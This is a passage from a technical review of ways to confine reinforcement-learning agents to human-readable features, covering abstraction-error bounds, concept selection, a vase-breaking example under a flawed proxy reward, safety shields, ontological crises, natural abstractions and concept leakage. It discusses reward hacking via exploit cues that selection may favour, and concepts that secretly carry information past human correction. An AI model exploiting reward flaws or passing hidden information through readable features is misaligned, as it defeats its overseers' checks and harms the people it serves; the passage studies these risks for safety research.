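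Actual losses can be far smaller. Raman and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Four states form a ring, and the agent can stay or move to either neighbour. It earns 1 for each step in state 1 or 3 and nothing in state 2 or 4. The agent sees only one yes-or-no concept, which the designers choose. With "the number is even", it moves if the answer is yes and stays if it is no, which is optimal and earns 9.5 on average with γ = 0.9. With "the number is divisible by 3", it can't tell states 1, 2 and 4 apart. It has to move in all three to reach state 3, so it also leaves state 1, where it should stay, and earns about 9.1.

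Staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so the abstraction error of "divisible by 3" is 1.9 and the bound is 380. But the agent's true loss is at most 0.9, from state 1. The bound can therefore show that a feature list is safe to use, but a large bound is poor evidence that the list is bad.

Abel and colleagues merged more and more states in several small problems, all with γ = 0.95, and found that the way performance declined depended on the task. In the problem with random transitions, the agent's reward fell smoothly because many policies were nearly as good as the best one. In a taxi problem, the agent lost nothing at first, but its reward dropped sharply once ε passed roughly 0.02. They explain that an agent earns no reward at all if it loses information it needs to reach its goal. A designer who removes features one at a time may see no warning before such a drop.

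### Decision-Relevant Selection

A designer choosing ten concepts from 40 candidates has about 850 million possible lists, and can train an agent on only a few. Raman and colleagues propose an algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection, that uses the abstraction error to choose a list without training an agent on each one.

1. The designers assemble a bank of K yes-or-no concepts. For a task such as balancing a pole on a cart, these might include "the pole leans to the right by more than a certain angle".
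2. They train an ordinary agent without confinement and use a neural network to estimate the long-run value of each of its actions.
3. They let this agent run and record the states it visits. For each pair of states they compute a distance D(s, s′), the largest difference between the two states in the value of any action.
4. An optimisation program picks at most k concepts from the bank so as to minimise the sum of D(s, s′) × (1 − Y(s, s′)) over all pairs. Y(s, s′) can be 1 only if at least one chosen concept has different values in the two states, and is otherwise 0. The sum therefore adds up the distances between states that the chosen concepts fail to separate.
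5. The designers train a new agent that reads only the chosen concepts.

The program must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the ordinary agent would act differently. If no set of k concepts can do this, the requirement drops by five percentage points at a time until one can.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice the problem is manageable because an agent encounters few of the possible combinations of concepts. Pong's 228 candidate concepts allow 2²²⁸ combinations, but only 1,951 appeared in 200,000 steps. Selection took less than ten minutes in every test, while training the agents could take hours.

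Raman and colleagues prove that a version of the algorithm finds the k concepts with the smallest abstraction error, which limits the loss through the bound above. This version drops the 75% requirement and adds a rule that a pair counts as separated only if the concepts also separate every pair that is further apart. The rule is necessary because a small sum does not imply a small maximum. Suppose one set of concepts merges a single pair at distance 10, while another merges 20 pairs at distance 1. The first set has the smaller sum (10 versus 20), but its abstraction error is ten times as large.

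Raman and colleagues left this rule out of their experiments because they found it too pessimistic and it lowered the reward in the pole-balancing task. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the algorithm they tested. Even if it did, it would be weak, because an error of up to δ in the estimated action values raises the guaranteed abstraction error by 4δ. With γ = 0.9, an estimation error of only 0.00125 would add 1 to the bound.

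The distances between states depend on the reward used in training, so a fact that matters for safety but not for reward has no influence on which concepts the algorithm selects, while a cue for an exploit may have a great deal. In the earlier example, the exploit earned a reward of 50 when the flaw was open and −10 when it was closed. These two states are at least 60 apart if nothing else differs between them, so the algorithm would give high priority to separating them. If the bank contains a concept that reveals the flaw, the algorithm will probably choose it. Designers who want to prevent reward hacking by hiding a cue from the agent therefore have to remove it from the bank first, along with any concepts that give it away.

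### Results on five tasks

Raman and colleagues tested the algorithm on CartPole, a pole-balancing task; MiniGrid, where an agent fetches a key to open a door; the Atari games Pong and Boxing; and a simulated diabetic patient who needs insulin doses. In the main tests, the algorithm could choose a quarter of the concepts in the bank, which meant 3 of 12 in CartPole, 11 of 44 in MiniGrid and 57 of 228 in Pong. They compared it with three simpler methods: choosing concepts at random, choosing those whose values varied most, and ranking concepts by how well each accounted for differences in action values.

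When the agents received the true values of the concepts, the algorithm's choices earned more reward than those of the best simpler method in four of the five tasks, by 159% in CartPole, 44% in glucose control, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing. The algorithm did poorly in Pong. It minimises a sum that is only a proxy for reward, so the concepts with the lowest sum may not earn the most reward. When neural networks had to predict the concepts from images, the algorithm was at or near the top in all four tasks tested, including Pong. This comparison left out glucose control, where predicting the concepts was trivial.

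In MiniGrid, the algorithm selected on average three of the four concepts about which way the agent was facing, while the variance and ranking methods selected none of them. An agent that moves by turning and walking forward can hardly plan a route without knowing its direction. The algorithm selected only two of the 20 concepts about where the key and the door were.

These results show that the algorithm beats simple rules, but not that it beats a thoughtful person. The only comparison with human choices used bird photographs common in work on concept bottlenecks, for which most researchers use 112 of the 312 available concepts. The algorithm picked the same 112, and with only 80 concepts it performed within 0.6% of the manual list. However, the variance method also picked the same 112. The algorithm also uses action values to account for long-term consequences, and classifying a photograph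 has none.

Good selection also cannot make up for too few concepts, or for concepts that are often wrong. Raman and colleagues scored CartPole agents from 0 to 100, where 100 is the maximum reward of 500. No agent scored above 38 with two concepts, or above 43 with concepts that were right 85% of the time. With three concepts that were right 95% of the time, the score reached 77. MiniGrid agents scored 93 at the same accuracy, but 95% accuracy was not enough for near-optimal reward in Pong or glucose control. In MiniGrid, less accurate concepts mainly slowed learning, while having fewer concepts lowered the reward that agents eventually reached.

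### How many concepts to keep

Adding a concept can never increase the abstraction error, because it only separates states that the agent previously treated as the same. But it makes the agent harder to read. A person could check all eight rows of a policy table for CartPole and, with patience, all 2,048 for MiniGrid, but not the roughly 144 quadrillion that 57 concepts allow in Pong.

The number of situations that actually occur is more manageable. All 228 Pong concepts together produced 1,951 combinations in the recorded play, so any 57 of them would have produced at most that many. Someone could go through a list of this length, but it would cover only the situations that one agent visited, and a differently trained agent may reach others. They would also have to run the agent to find each action, because Raman and colleagues used a neural network with two layers of 256 units as the policy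 for Pong, and the concepts make only its inputs readable, not its calculations.

A longer list can also slow learning if the extra features are irrelevant. Abel tested this in a grid of four rooms where the agent could repaint the whole floor, but the colour affected nothing else. Agents learned good policies faster when their feature map merged states with similar action values, which let them ignore the colour. When Abel removed the colours from a larger version of the grid, there was little left to merge and the feature maps made almost no difference.

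So designers do not always have to trade competence for readability. Dropping irrelevant features improves readability and may speed up training, and the two goals conflict only when designers drop features the agent needs. They can find this point by training agents with several values of k and comparing each with the unconfined agent, which they have already trained for the selection. If the reward levels off at 12 concepts, there is little reason to use 30. If it is still rising at 30, they have to decide how much reward to give up for readability. The sudden drop in the taxi problem is a reason to keep a few more concepts than the apparent minimum.

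### Who writes the candidates

Decision-Relevant Selection automatically chooses features from a bank of candidates, but it doesn't create the bank. Raman and colleagues mention people and large language models as sources of candidates. For their own control tasks, they built the banks by hand, splitting readings such as position and speed at several thresholds each.

Handwritten concepts can be clear to people and still be useless to the agent. In another version of the four-room grid, Abel tried a feature map that seemed useful but told the agent only which room it was in, and learning collapsed. An agent with this feature must follow the same rule everywhere in a room, so it cannot head up from one corner and down from another to reach the same doorway. A selection algorithm may avoid such mistakes by selecting other concepts, if the bank contains any.

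The main argument for letting a language model propose candidates is that it can quickly suggest hundreds, including some that the designers would not have thought of. A large bank also adds little to the time selection takes. When Raman and colleagues doubled the Pong bank to more than 400 concepts by adding redundant ones, the running time rose by only 23%. But every concept needs an extractor, and someone has to check that its name means what people will take it to mean. A long generated list is also more likely to include a cue for an exploit, which the algorithm may select because it is so valuable. A handwritten bank gives designers more control over this, but it takes more work and covers a narrower range of ideas. A reasonable compromise would be to have a model propose concepts, have people remove the ones they distrust or can't explain, and run the selection on the rest.

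Neither source guarantees that the bank is complete, and the algorithm will not reveal a missing concept. To save computation, Raman and colleagues treat two states as one if they agree on every concept in the bank, so the algorithm never compares states that differ only in something the bank lacks. For example, if nobody had listed the parcel as a concept for the delivery robot, the algorithm would count a loaded and an empty robot in the middle square as the same state.

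## Checking what the chosen features leave out

Decision-Relevant Selection can also drop a concept in its bank if the concept matters to the owner but doesn't affect the reward used in training. The resulting feature list can be perfect for earning a flawed proxy reward and still lead to harm.

### The vase on the short route

Suppose a robot makes one delivery a day and can take either of two routes. Its proxy reward is 10 for the short route and 9 for the long route. On half the days, a vase stands on the short route, and the robot breaks it if it goes that way. The owner then loses 20, which the proxy reward leaves out.

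| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, any day | 10 | 9 |
| True reward, no vase | 10 | 9 |
| True reward, vase | −10 | 9 |

Under the proxy, each route has the same value whether or not there is a vase. The abstraction error from giving the two kinds of day the same features is therefore zero, and the value-loss bound correctly guarantees that the agent loses no proxy reward. Decision-Relevant Selection would gain nothing by selecting the concept "there is a vase on the short route". Under the true reward, the short route is worth 10 on some days and −10 on others, so the same features have an abstraction error of 20.

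The next table shows the average true reward per day for four agents.

| | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Features leave out the vase | 0 | 9 |
| Features include the vase | 0 | 9.5 |

Both agents trained on the proxy take the short route every day, which earns 10 half the time and −10 the other half. An agent trained on the true reward without the vase feature can't change its route based on whether there is a vase, so it always takes the long one. An agent trained on the true reward with the feature takes the long route only when there is a vase, and averages 9.5.

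Designers can raise the average from 0 to 9 by correcting only the reward. Correcting the features alone improves nothing, because a robot that loses nothing by breaking the vase will not go round it. Once the reward is corrected, the robot still loses the last 0.5 by taking the long route on days when the short one is clear. No later change to the reward can restore this, so the designers would have to add the vase to the feature list and train the agent again.

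Proxy scores don't show any of this. The two agents trained on the proxy both score 10 a day on it, so designers who compare them will conclude that the vase feature is useless. Somebody has to look at the house to see the difference. If the owner then complains about broken vases, designers can give an agent with the vase feature a rule to take the long route when there is a vase. Without the feature, the only rule that protects the vase is to take the long route every day.

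Correcting the reward also does less for rare hazards than for common ones. Suppose the vase is there on a fraction q of days. For an agent that cannot see it but trains on the true reward, the short route is worth 10 − 20q on average. That is more than the long route's 9 if q is below 5%, so the agent takes the short route every day below that threshold and the long route every day above it. With a vase on 4% of days, it earns 9.2 on average and breaks a vase about once every 25 days, while an agent that sees the vase earns 9.96 and breaks none. The average loss from the missing feature is 19q for q up to 5% and 1 − q beyond that, so it peaks at 0.95 when the vase is there on exactly 5% of days.

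### Enough for the task and enough for safety

The same problem arises in world models, which learn to predict the results of an agent's actions. They compress past observations into an internal state, and this can discard information just as a feature list does. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 works, distinguishes task sufficiency from safety sufficiency. Two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. An internal state that treats them as the same is sufficient for the task but not for safety. The paper warns that a feature's irrelevance to reward is not evidence that it is irrelevant to safety.

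They see this risk in models that learn only what planning for a task requires. MuZero, for example, learns to predict rewards and values for its search but not to reconstruct what it observes. Object-centric models make positions and distances easier to inspect, but they can miss rare objects or objects hidden behind others.

The distinction is a matter of logic, and the experiments that Wang and colleagues cite support it only indirectly. RePo trains a world model to keep information relevant to reward and to how the environment changes, while becoming less sensitive to visual distractions. Policy-Shaped Prediction reports that highly predictable distractions still cause problems for leading agents. Together they show that what a model learns to represent can differ from what an agent needs for control. But Wang and colleagues point out that these experiments measured task performance,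 so they do not show which internal features carry information about a hazard.

SafeDreamer and PIGDreamer come closer because they measure a safety cost separately from reward. SafeDreamer trains an agent inside a world model to earn reward while limiting that cost. PIGDreamer does this for agents that see only part of the state, and during training it uses information that the agent will not have afterwards. Both rely on costs that the researchers specified, which may not cover every hazard. Wang and colleagues do not describe an experiment that removes a feature that matters for safety but not for reward, as in the vase case, and then measures the damage.

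Their review also separates omitted objectives from underestimated costs. An omitted objective is a harm that appears nowhere in the reward, cost or constraints, and it can be fixed with a better reward. The robot trained on the proxy has this fault. An underestimated cost is a harm that the designers specified but the agent predicts to be smaller than it is, and it can be fixed with better features. The blind robot trained on the true reward has a version of this fault. It expects the short route to do 10 worth of damage every day, when the real figure is 20 on some days and 0 on others.

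Designers can look for missing safety features by computing the abstraction error a second time with costs instead of rewards. If C(s, a) is the long-run safety cost of an action, the error is

max |C(s, a) − C(s′, a)|, over all actions a and all s, s′ with g(s) = g(s′).

In the vase example this is 20, although the error for the proxy reward is zero. A selection algorithm could use the larger of the two differences as its distance between states. However, designers who can assign a numerical penalty to a broken vase could subtract it from the reward instead. The separate check is more useful when they know that an outcome is unacceptable but can't say how large the penalty should be.

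### Keeping unsafe states apart

One way to use such knowledge is to build the state abstraction around it. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) does this with a rule called the safety invariant, which requires every unsafe state the agent has visited to belong to a group marked unsafe. The rule allows safe states to end up in an unsafe group by mistake.

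1. The agent explores, and the system records each state it visits as a list of numbers, such as coordinates. Some states carry the label "unsafe". In one test the agent crosses a frozen lake, and the unsafe states are holes in the ice.
2. An optimisation program finds the smallest set of boxes that covers every unsafe state on record. A box is a range for each number, for example a horizontal position between 3 and 4 and a vertical position between 5 and 7. The boxes may also cover some safe states, up to a limit of 5% in three of the tests and 15% in the fourth.
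3. If the agent discovers an unsafe state in a region marked safe, the program splits that region and puts a box around the new state.
4. To keep the number of regions manageable, the program merges neighbouring regions if they have the same label and if every action has nearly the same chance of leading to an unsafe region from both. "Nearly" means within a tolerance ε, which was 0.01 or 0.05.

The limit in step 2 usually cannot be zero, because a hazard with a curved or slanting edge does not fit neatly into boxes. Step 4 merges states freely in open areas and keeps finer distinctions near hazards. It reduced 3,200 states to 30 regions in one grid, but only reduced 64 squares to 50 on the frozen lake, which has holes in many places.

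Ji and Filieri let the policy read the full state instead of confining it to these regions. They used the regions to work out how the agent was likely to reach unsafe states, then built small simulations in which it could practise avoiding them. Across four tasks, this raised the safety rate during exploration by 40.3% on average compared with standard learning methods. The rate rose from 30% to 57% in the large grid and from 68% to 78% in a simulated Mars rover task. The agents earned about as much reward as before, or slightly more, except in the rover task, where reward fell from 0.95 to 0.86.

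These results support the practice method, but a confined agent that saw only the regions might behave differently. In the vase example, designers would need more than labels to protect the vase, because standing at the fork between the two routes is safe every day and the harm happens one step later. Step 4 protects the vase by keeping the program from merging vase days with other days at the fork, since the short route leads to an unsafe state with probability 1 on vase days and 0 on others.

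However, step 4 checks only one step ahead. If the fork is five steps before the vase, every action at the fork leads somewhere safe on both kinds of day, so the program may merge the two cases. Ji and Filieri's agent could still see the vase from the fork, but a confined agent could not, even though it has to choose its route there.

A longer lookahead solves this. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) computes, for each state and action, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. A shield, which is a filter on the agent's actions, then blocks any action whose chance exceeds a limit λ. Designers could require the feature list to distinguish any two states in which the shield would block different actions. If the robot cannot turn back once it has set off, and n steps are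 enough to reach the vase, the shield blocks the short route at the fork only on days when the vase is there. The list would then have to include the vase.

Scarbro and colleagues also address the case where an agent does not know which state it is in. Their example is an aeroplane that steers along a taxiway by camera. A neural network maps each image to a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a probability the designers choose. The shield allows an action only if it would allow that action at every position in the set.

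The same rule can apply to states that a feature list merges. A robot that can't see the vase can't rule out that it's there, so the shield leaves it only the long route. Even if it trained on the proxy, it then earns 9 a day instead of 0. A robot with both the shield and the vase feature earns 9.5. In this example, the shield therefore makes up for the faulty reward but not for the missing feature.

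If the features merge too many different situations, there may be no action that is allowed in all of them. Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state and suggest that the system could then stop or hand control to a person. Small risks also add up over many steps. For an agent that perceives its state perfectly, starts safely and never gets stuck, they prove that the chance of reaching an unsafe state within m steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ. With λ = 1% and 50 steps, this upper bound is 39.5%.

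All these methods need someone to say which states are unsafe. Ji and Filieri assume that the labels are available and that the agent discovers unsafe states only by entering them, so the robot would have to break a vase to learn that doing so is unsafe. Their boxes also have a minimum size, so a narrow safe passage between two hazards may stay marked unsafe. If the best route runs through that passage, their agent becomes less likely to try it, and an agent confined to the regions might have no way to find it. People also forget to label some harms. Wang and colleagues note that a safety cost based only on collisions could miss spills, dropped objects and excessive force.

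### Goals written for an outdated model

Designers can add spills to the list once they think of them. Preparing for a goal whose terms stop making sense is harder. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to its ontology, the states or things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, its goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

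In his example, an agent that models the world using only classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its predictions are now more accurate, but nothing in the new model defines temperature.

De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into a state of the old one and scoring the result with the old goal. If U gives the value of each old state and φ translates new states into old ones, the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)). If the translation is uncertain, φ gives a probability for each old state, and the agent averages U over them using those probabilities.

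To find φ, he uses the fact that both models describe the same world. He adds a second translation, ψ, from old states to new ones. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there what an action will do, and translating the answer back should give about the same result as predicting it in the new model:

ψ T₀ φ ≈ T₁, for every action.

Here T₀ and T₁ are tables of what the action does in the old and new models. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. A search program adjusts φ and ψ to minimize the total mismatch.

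He tested this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second square, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives a value of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect.

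The result is less clear if the goal is to stand in the second square from the left. The middle square then has a value of about 0.5, because it matches the old second square with a probability of about one half. Comparing the two models cannot settle whether the agent should get half credit for standing there, because that depends on what the designers intended. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

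The translation φ has the same form as a feature map, since it turns a detailed state into the goal's terms. A confined agent with a fixed feature list avoids an ontological crisis in the sense that its goal always stays defined, but the world may not fit the list. If the list has four positions and the corridor has five squares, the extractor must assign the middle square to one of the four, and the agent will treat that assignment as fact. De Blanc also considers writing the goal in terms of the agent's raw input, whose meaning never changes. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent may manipulate a signal that only stands in for it.

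### What human concepts refer to

Human goals can have this problem even if nobody replaces a model. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, starts from the observation that people mostly care about things they infer rather than observe directly, which statisticians call latent variables. For example, people want strangers they will never meet to be happy. They want such things to actually be true, not just to appear true.

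The essay gives the example of an AI that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a remote country. People will not mark that world down if the pictures don't show the genocide. If the pictures include news photos of mass graves, people will rank the world low, and the AI may learn that they prefer genocides to go unreported.

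Some human concepts may refer to nothing, so a better camera would not solve the whole problem. For example, someone might value the happiness of ghosts. If ghosts do not exist, an AI cannot check or improve their happiness. An AI that uses the human's model of the world may make bad predictions, because that model may be wrong, but an AI that uses a better model may find nothing in it that matches what the human cares about. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

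Designers can put "the customer is happy" on a feature list, but the extractor must compute it from something observable, perhaps a smile. The agent then receives a number that describes the customer's face, even though the feature's name refers to the customer's state of mind.

Wentworth proposes the natural abstraction hypothesis as a solution. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* states that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of summary information, that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example that even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tree reveals something about the others. If the hypothesis is true, a capable AI will probably have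 a concept of a tree that the designers' word "tree" can refer to.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives this idea a mathematical form. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A variable Λ is a natural latent for them if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The bias of a bent coin comes close to meeting both conditions for two long series of tosses. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second series from the first, and either series is enough to estimate the bias well. The paper shows that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a concept in one agent's model translates into another's. The result also applies when a new theory replaces an old one. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new one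 uses its own variables to explain how those parts interact, then a natural latent from the old theory is guaranteed to have a counterpart in the new one. People would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

The second condition suggests a test for a proposed feature. The presence of a vase on the short route does well, because a camera at either end of the hallway could establish it. Hardly anything in the hallway reveals that the vase was a wedding present, so that feature does badly, although it may explain why breaking the vase carries a penalty of 20. So even if the hypothesis holds for objects, it may not hold for the reasons people value them.

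The natural abstraction hypothesis has critics. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work, separates the claim that many minds learn similar concepts from the claim that a particular piece of mathematics describes those concepts, and criticises the progress made so far. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, argues that the theory has too few worked examples and that its mathematics is only loosely tied to them. A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that alignment becomes much easier only if each thing has one natural description, and that competing schools in science suggest a thing can have several useful ones. The commenter is still optimistic that an AI could learn enough useful concepts to include ours.

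### Writing concepts in or finding them later

If capable AI systems learn human concepts anyway, designers may not need to confine an agent to a list of features. They could train it freely and then find the concepts inside it. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay from January 2023, argues for this approach. Suppose people could fully read and edit an AI's model of the world, but not its plans or goals. They could find the variable for what they care about and base the reward on it instead of on its visible signs. They could even discard the rest of the AI and train a new policy on top of the model. They would not have to think of every important concept beforehand, and they could use the AI's own best predictions along with the concepts.

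The essay gives two reasons to expect such a model to be readable. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis. The other is that many parts of an AI, such as its planner and its learned habits, would have to draw on the same model, so it would have to store concepts in a consistent format. If people worked out the format, they might be able to read the whole model at once.

Its author concedes that evidence from the language models of the time was mixed. When researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being there but did not mention it when asked about Rome. A model that kept its facts about Rome in one place should have done both. The author suspects that researchers had not yet found the unified world model inside the system, or that only more capable systems would have one. Models are far more capable now, so this example is weak evidence about current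 ones.

Finding concepts later doesn't avoid the vase problem either. The same essay argues that an AI learning to drive would discard information about aeroplanes overhead, because they never affect its driving. By the same reasoning, a model that learns only what it needs to earn a proxy reward may discard information about the vase, and people searching the model later wouldn't find it. To prevent this, designers would have to train the model to predict what happens in the house, even when it doesn't affect the reward.

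The best argument for specifying concepts in advance is that they stay fixed. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a scenario in which designers succeed in making a system accept correction from humans, but the system later revises its model so thoroughly that it no longer has a concept of humans. It then behaves in strange and possibly catastrophic ways. A fixed feature list prevents that revision. Designers could also use a list to exclude certain concepts. The essay mentions limiting a system to fundamental physics, which would make it harder for the system to model people's psychology and manipulate them.

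The same essay raises the main objection, that a fixed set of concepts may severely limit learning because some new beliefs need new concepts. De Blanc likewise says that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. How much this matters depends on the task. A delivery robot can do its job without new concepts in physics, but a system that designs materials might need them.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also suggests where each approach is likely to fail. It predicts that even very advanced systems will recognise dogs and tables by much the same features as people do, since there may be no better way. It predicts that they will develop unfamiliar concepts in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own, and in specialised activities. For example, only someone inventing or playing chess would think of the concept of a pawn. If this is right, everyday concepts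 are the easiest to write down and the most likely to appear in a learned model. A written list is the simpler option for a household robot, since it needs no tools for reading a neural network. For a scientific system, the list would leave out too much, but the learned model might also be unreadable.

Designers of a confined agent can combine the two approaches by using a learned model to check their list of features. They train a separate model to predict what the cameras will show after each action, then search for pairs of situations that have the same features but very different predicted outcomes. In the house, for example, two days might have identical features, but the model predicts that the short route will lead to a clean floor on one day and broken china on the other. A person who compares the two predictions will know what to add to the list, even if nobody had thought of vases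 before.

This check would find many differences that don't matter, such as changes in the light, and a person would have to sort through them. The model also needs examples of things breaking to predict breakage, and these may be scarce for rare hazards. Finally, a person can object only to harms that the predicted pictures show, which is the same problem as with the genocide that never reaches the news.

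## Turning raw input into named features

After designers choose a feature list, the agent still needs an extractor to compute each feature from camera images or other raw input. If the extractor makes mistakes, or its output carries more information than the feature's name suggests, the agent is not confined in the way its designers think.

### SCoBots, stage by stage

The Atari agents of Delfosse and colleagues, SCoBots, turn pixels into actions in four stages.

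1. An object extractor lists the objects in recent frames with their category, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous positions.
2. Fixed functions compute relations from this list, such as the distance between two objects along each axis, or an object's speed. People write these functions, so the agent learns nothing at this stage.
3. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units reads the relations and learns by reinforcement learning which action to take.
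4. An algorithm called VIPER copies the trained network's behaviour into a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. VIPER lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in the same states, and refits the tree to those answers.

In Pong, for example, the extractor might find the ball at (60, 76) in one frame and at (63, 80) in the next, when the agent's paddle is at (140, 100). The second stage then calculates that the ball is moving at 5 pixels per step and is 20 pixels from the paddle vertically. A tree could test whether that distance exceeds 8 pixels and, if so, move the paddle towards the ball. The network is trained first because it is easier to train than the tree, which then replaces it so that people can follow the tests.

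The tree depends on the relations much more than the network does. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them and kept only the objects' own properties, the network did noticeably worse in one game of nine, but the tree did worse in six. A network can subtract one position from another by itself, while a tree of this kind compares one number at a time with a threshold. Without the distance between ball and paddle, the tree has to check separate bands of positions for each. The Pong paddle is 16 pixels high and the ball can be anywhere in a range of 156 pixels, so the tree would need about ten bands to replace a single test.

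### Scores on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues trained each agent on 20 million frames, three times with different random seeds. In the guided version, people removed features they considered unnecessary and, in some games, including Kangaroo and Skiing, also added rewards. The last column gives pixel agents' scores on an older version of the games.

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Pixel agents | Pixel agents, older version |
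|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 51 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 100 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

On the newer version, guided SCoBots had a higher average score than pixel agents in seven games, though some of the gaps are small given only three runs. They did worse in Boxing and slightly worse in Freeway. The newer version repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chooses, and the last column shows that pixel agents do far worse under it than on the older version in Asterix and Kangaroo. There are no SCoBots scores for the older version, so it is unclear whether SCoBots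 would have matched pixel agents there.

The comparison also favours SCoBots because *OCAtari* supplied their object lists by reading the game's memory. Pixel agents had to learn to interpret the screen as well as play within the same 20 million frames, while SCoBots only had to learn to play. The experiment therefore mostly skips the hard step of perception, and a robot in a warehouse has no such memory to read. Delfosse and colleagues mention that object detectors trained without labels can replace *OCAtari* after training, but performance drops. The object lists also leave out mazes like the one in MsPacman, so someone would have to add a suitable feature, perhaps from a path-finding program.

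One test imitated an imperfect detector by making the extractor miss objects 5% of the time and shifting positions by random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels on each axis. The network version of the agent learned about as well as it did without these errors in every game except Kangaroo. This is encouraging, but the errors were small compared with a 16-pixel paddle, and random errors tend to cancel out over many frames. A detector that always misplaces the same object in the same corner of the screen could harm learning more.

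### The price of labels

When there is no game memory to read, designers usually train the extractor on examples that someone has labelled with the correct concept values. Zabounidis and colleagues' method assumes a correct label for every state the agent meets in training. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) adapted that method to five single-agent tasks, and the adapted version used between 1 million and 15 million labels per task.

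LICORICE is a training method that needs a few hundred or a few thousand labels. It divides this labelling budget between several rounds of three steps each.

1. The current agent plays, and the program keeps a random sample of the states it visits. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so labelling all of them would waste most of the budget.
2. Several copies of the extractor, trained separately on the labels so far, predict the concepts in each sampled state. The program asks for labels where the copies disagree most.
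3. The extractor trains on the enlarged set of labels. Its designers then freeze it, and the policy trains on its output.

The rounds are necessary because a better agent reaches new states. An extractor trained only on an unskilled agent's play may have had no examples of an open door.

| Task | Labels with LICORICE | Labels without a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing from images | 500 | 4 million |
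| Fetching a key to open a door | 300 | 4 million |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 300 | 1 million |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million |

With these budgets, LICORICE reached nearly 100% of the reward of an agent that received the true concepts. In pole balancing, the next best method with the same budget reached 36%. Each of the three ideas mattered most in a different task. Using a single round cut the reward to 53% in pole balancing, keeping consecutive frames cut it to 78% in the door task, and ignoring disagreement when labelling cut it to 58% in the obstacle task.

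Each label gives the value of every concept in one state, so 5,000 labels for Pong's seven concepts contain 35,000 values. The labels came from the games' own code or memory, whereas people would be slower and would make mistakes. Ye and colleagues tried GPT-4o, a language model from 2024 that can read images, as a cheaper labeller. The resulting agents reached 83% of the maximum reward in the door task and 88% in the obstacle task, but less than 25% in the other three, where the concepts included speeds and exact positions. Current models are much stronger, so the failures may be poor evidence of what automatic labelling can do now.

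*Escaping Local Views* (2026) uses no labels. Its agents learn unnamed concepts while fighting as a team in the video game StarCraft II, and the researchers then name each concept after the part of the observation it influences most. Switching off either of two concepts cut the win rate from 100% to zero over ten games. This shows that the policy depends on those concepts, but not that their names are accurate.

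### How a concept can carry more than its name

Leakage is information that passes through a concept bottleneck without being part of what the concepts' names convey. For example, take the delivery robot that chooses between a short route and a long one, and give it a single concept, "the front door is open". On half the days a vase stands on the short route, and the door has nothing to do with the vase. The extractor reports the concept as a probability:

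| | No vase | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Door closed | 0.05 | 0.15 |

If we round these values to 0 or 1, the extractor is right about the door every time. But a policy that sees the unrounded values can learn to take the long route whenever the value lies between 0.1 and 0.9, which happens exactly when there is a vase. Under the true reward it earns 9.5 a day instead of 9, as if the vase were on its feature list.

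The problem appears when a person corrects the concept. On a day with a vase and an open door, someone sees 0.85, checks the door, and changes the value to 1. The correction is accurate, but the policy treats 1 as a day without a vase, so it takes the short route and breaks the vase.

An extractor can learn such a code when it trains jointly with the policy, because the training then minimises a combined loss:

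task loss + λ × concept loss.

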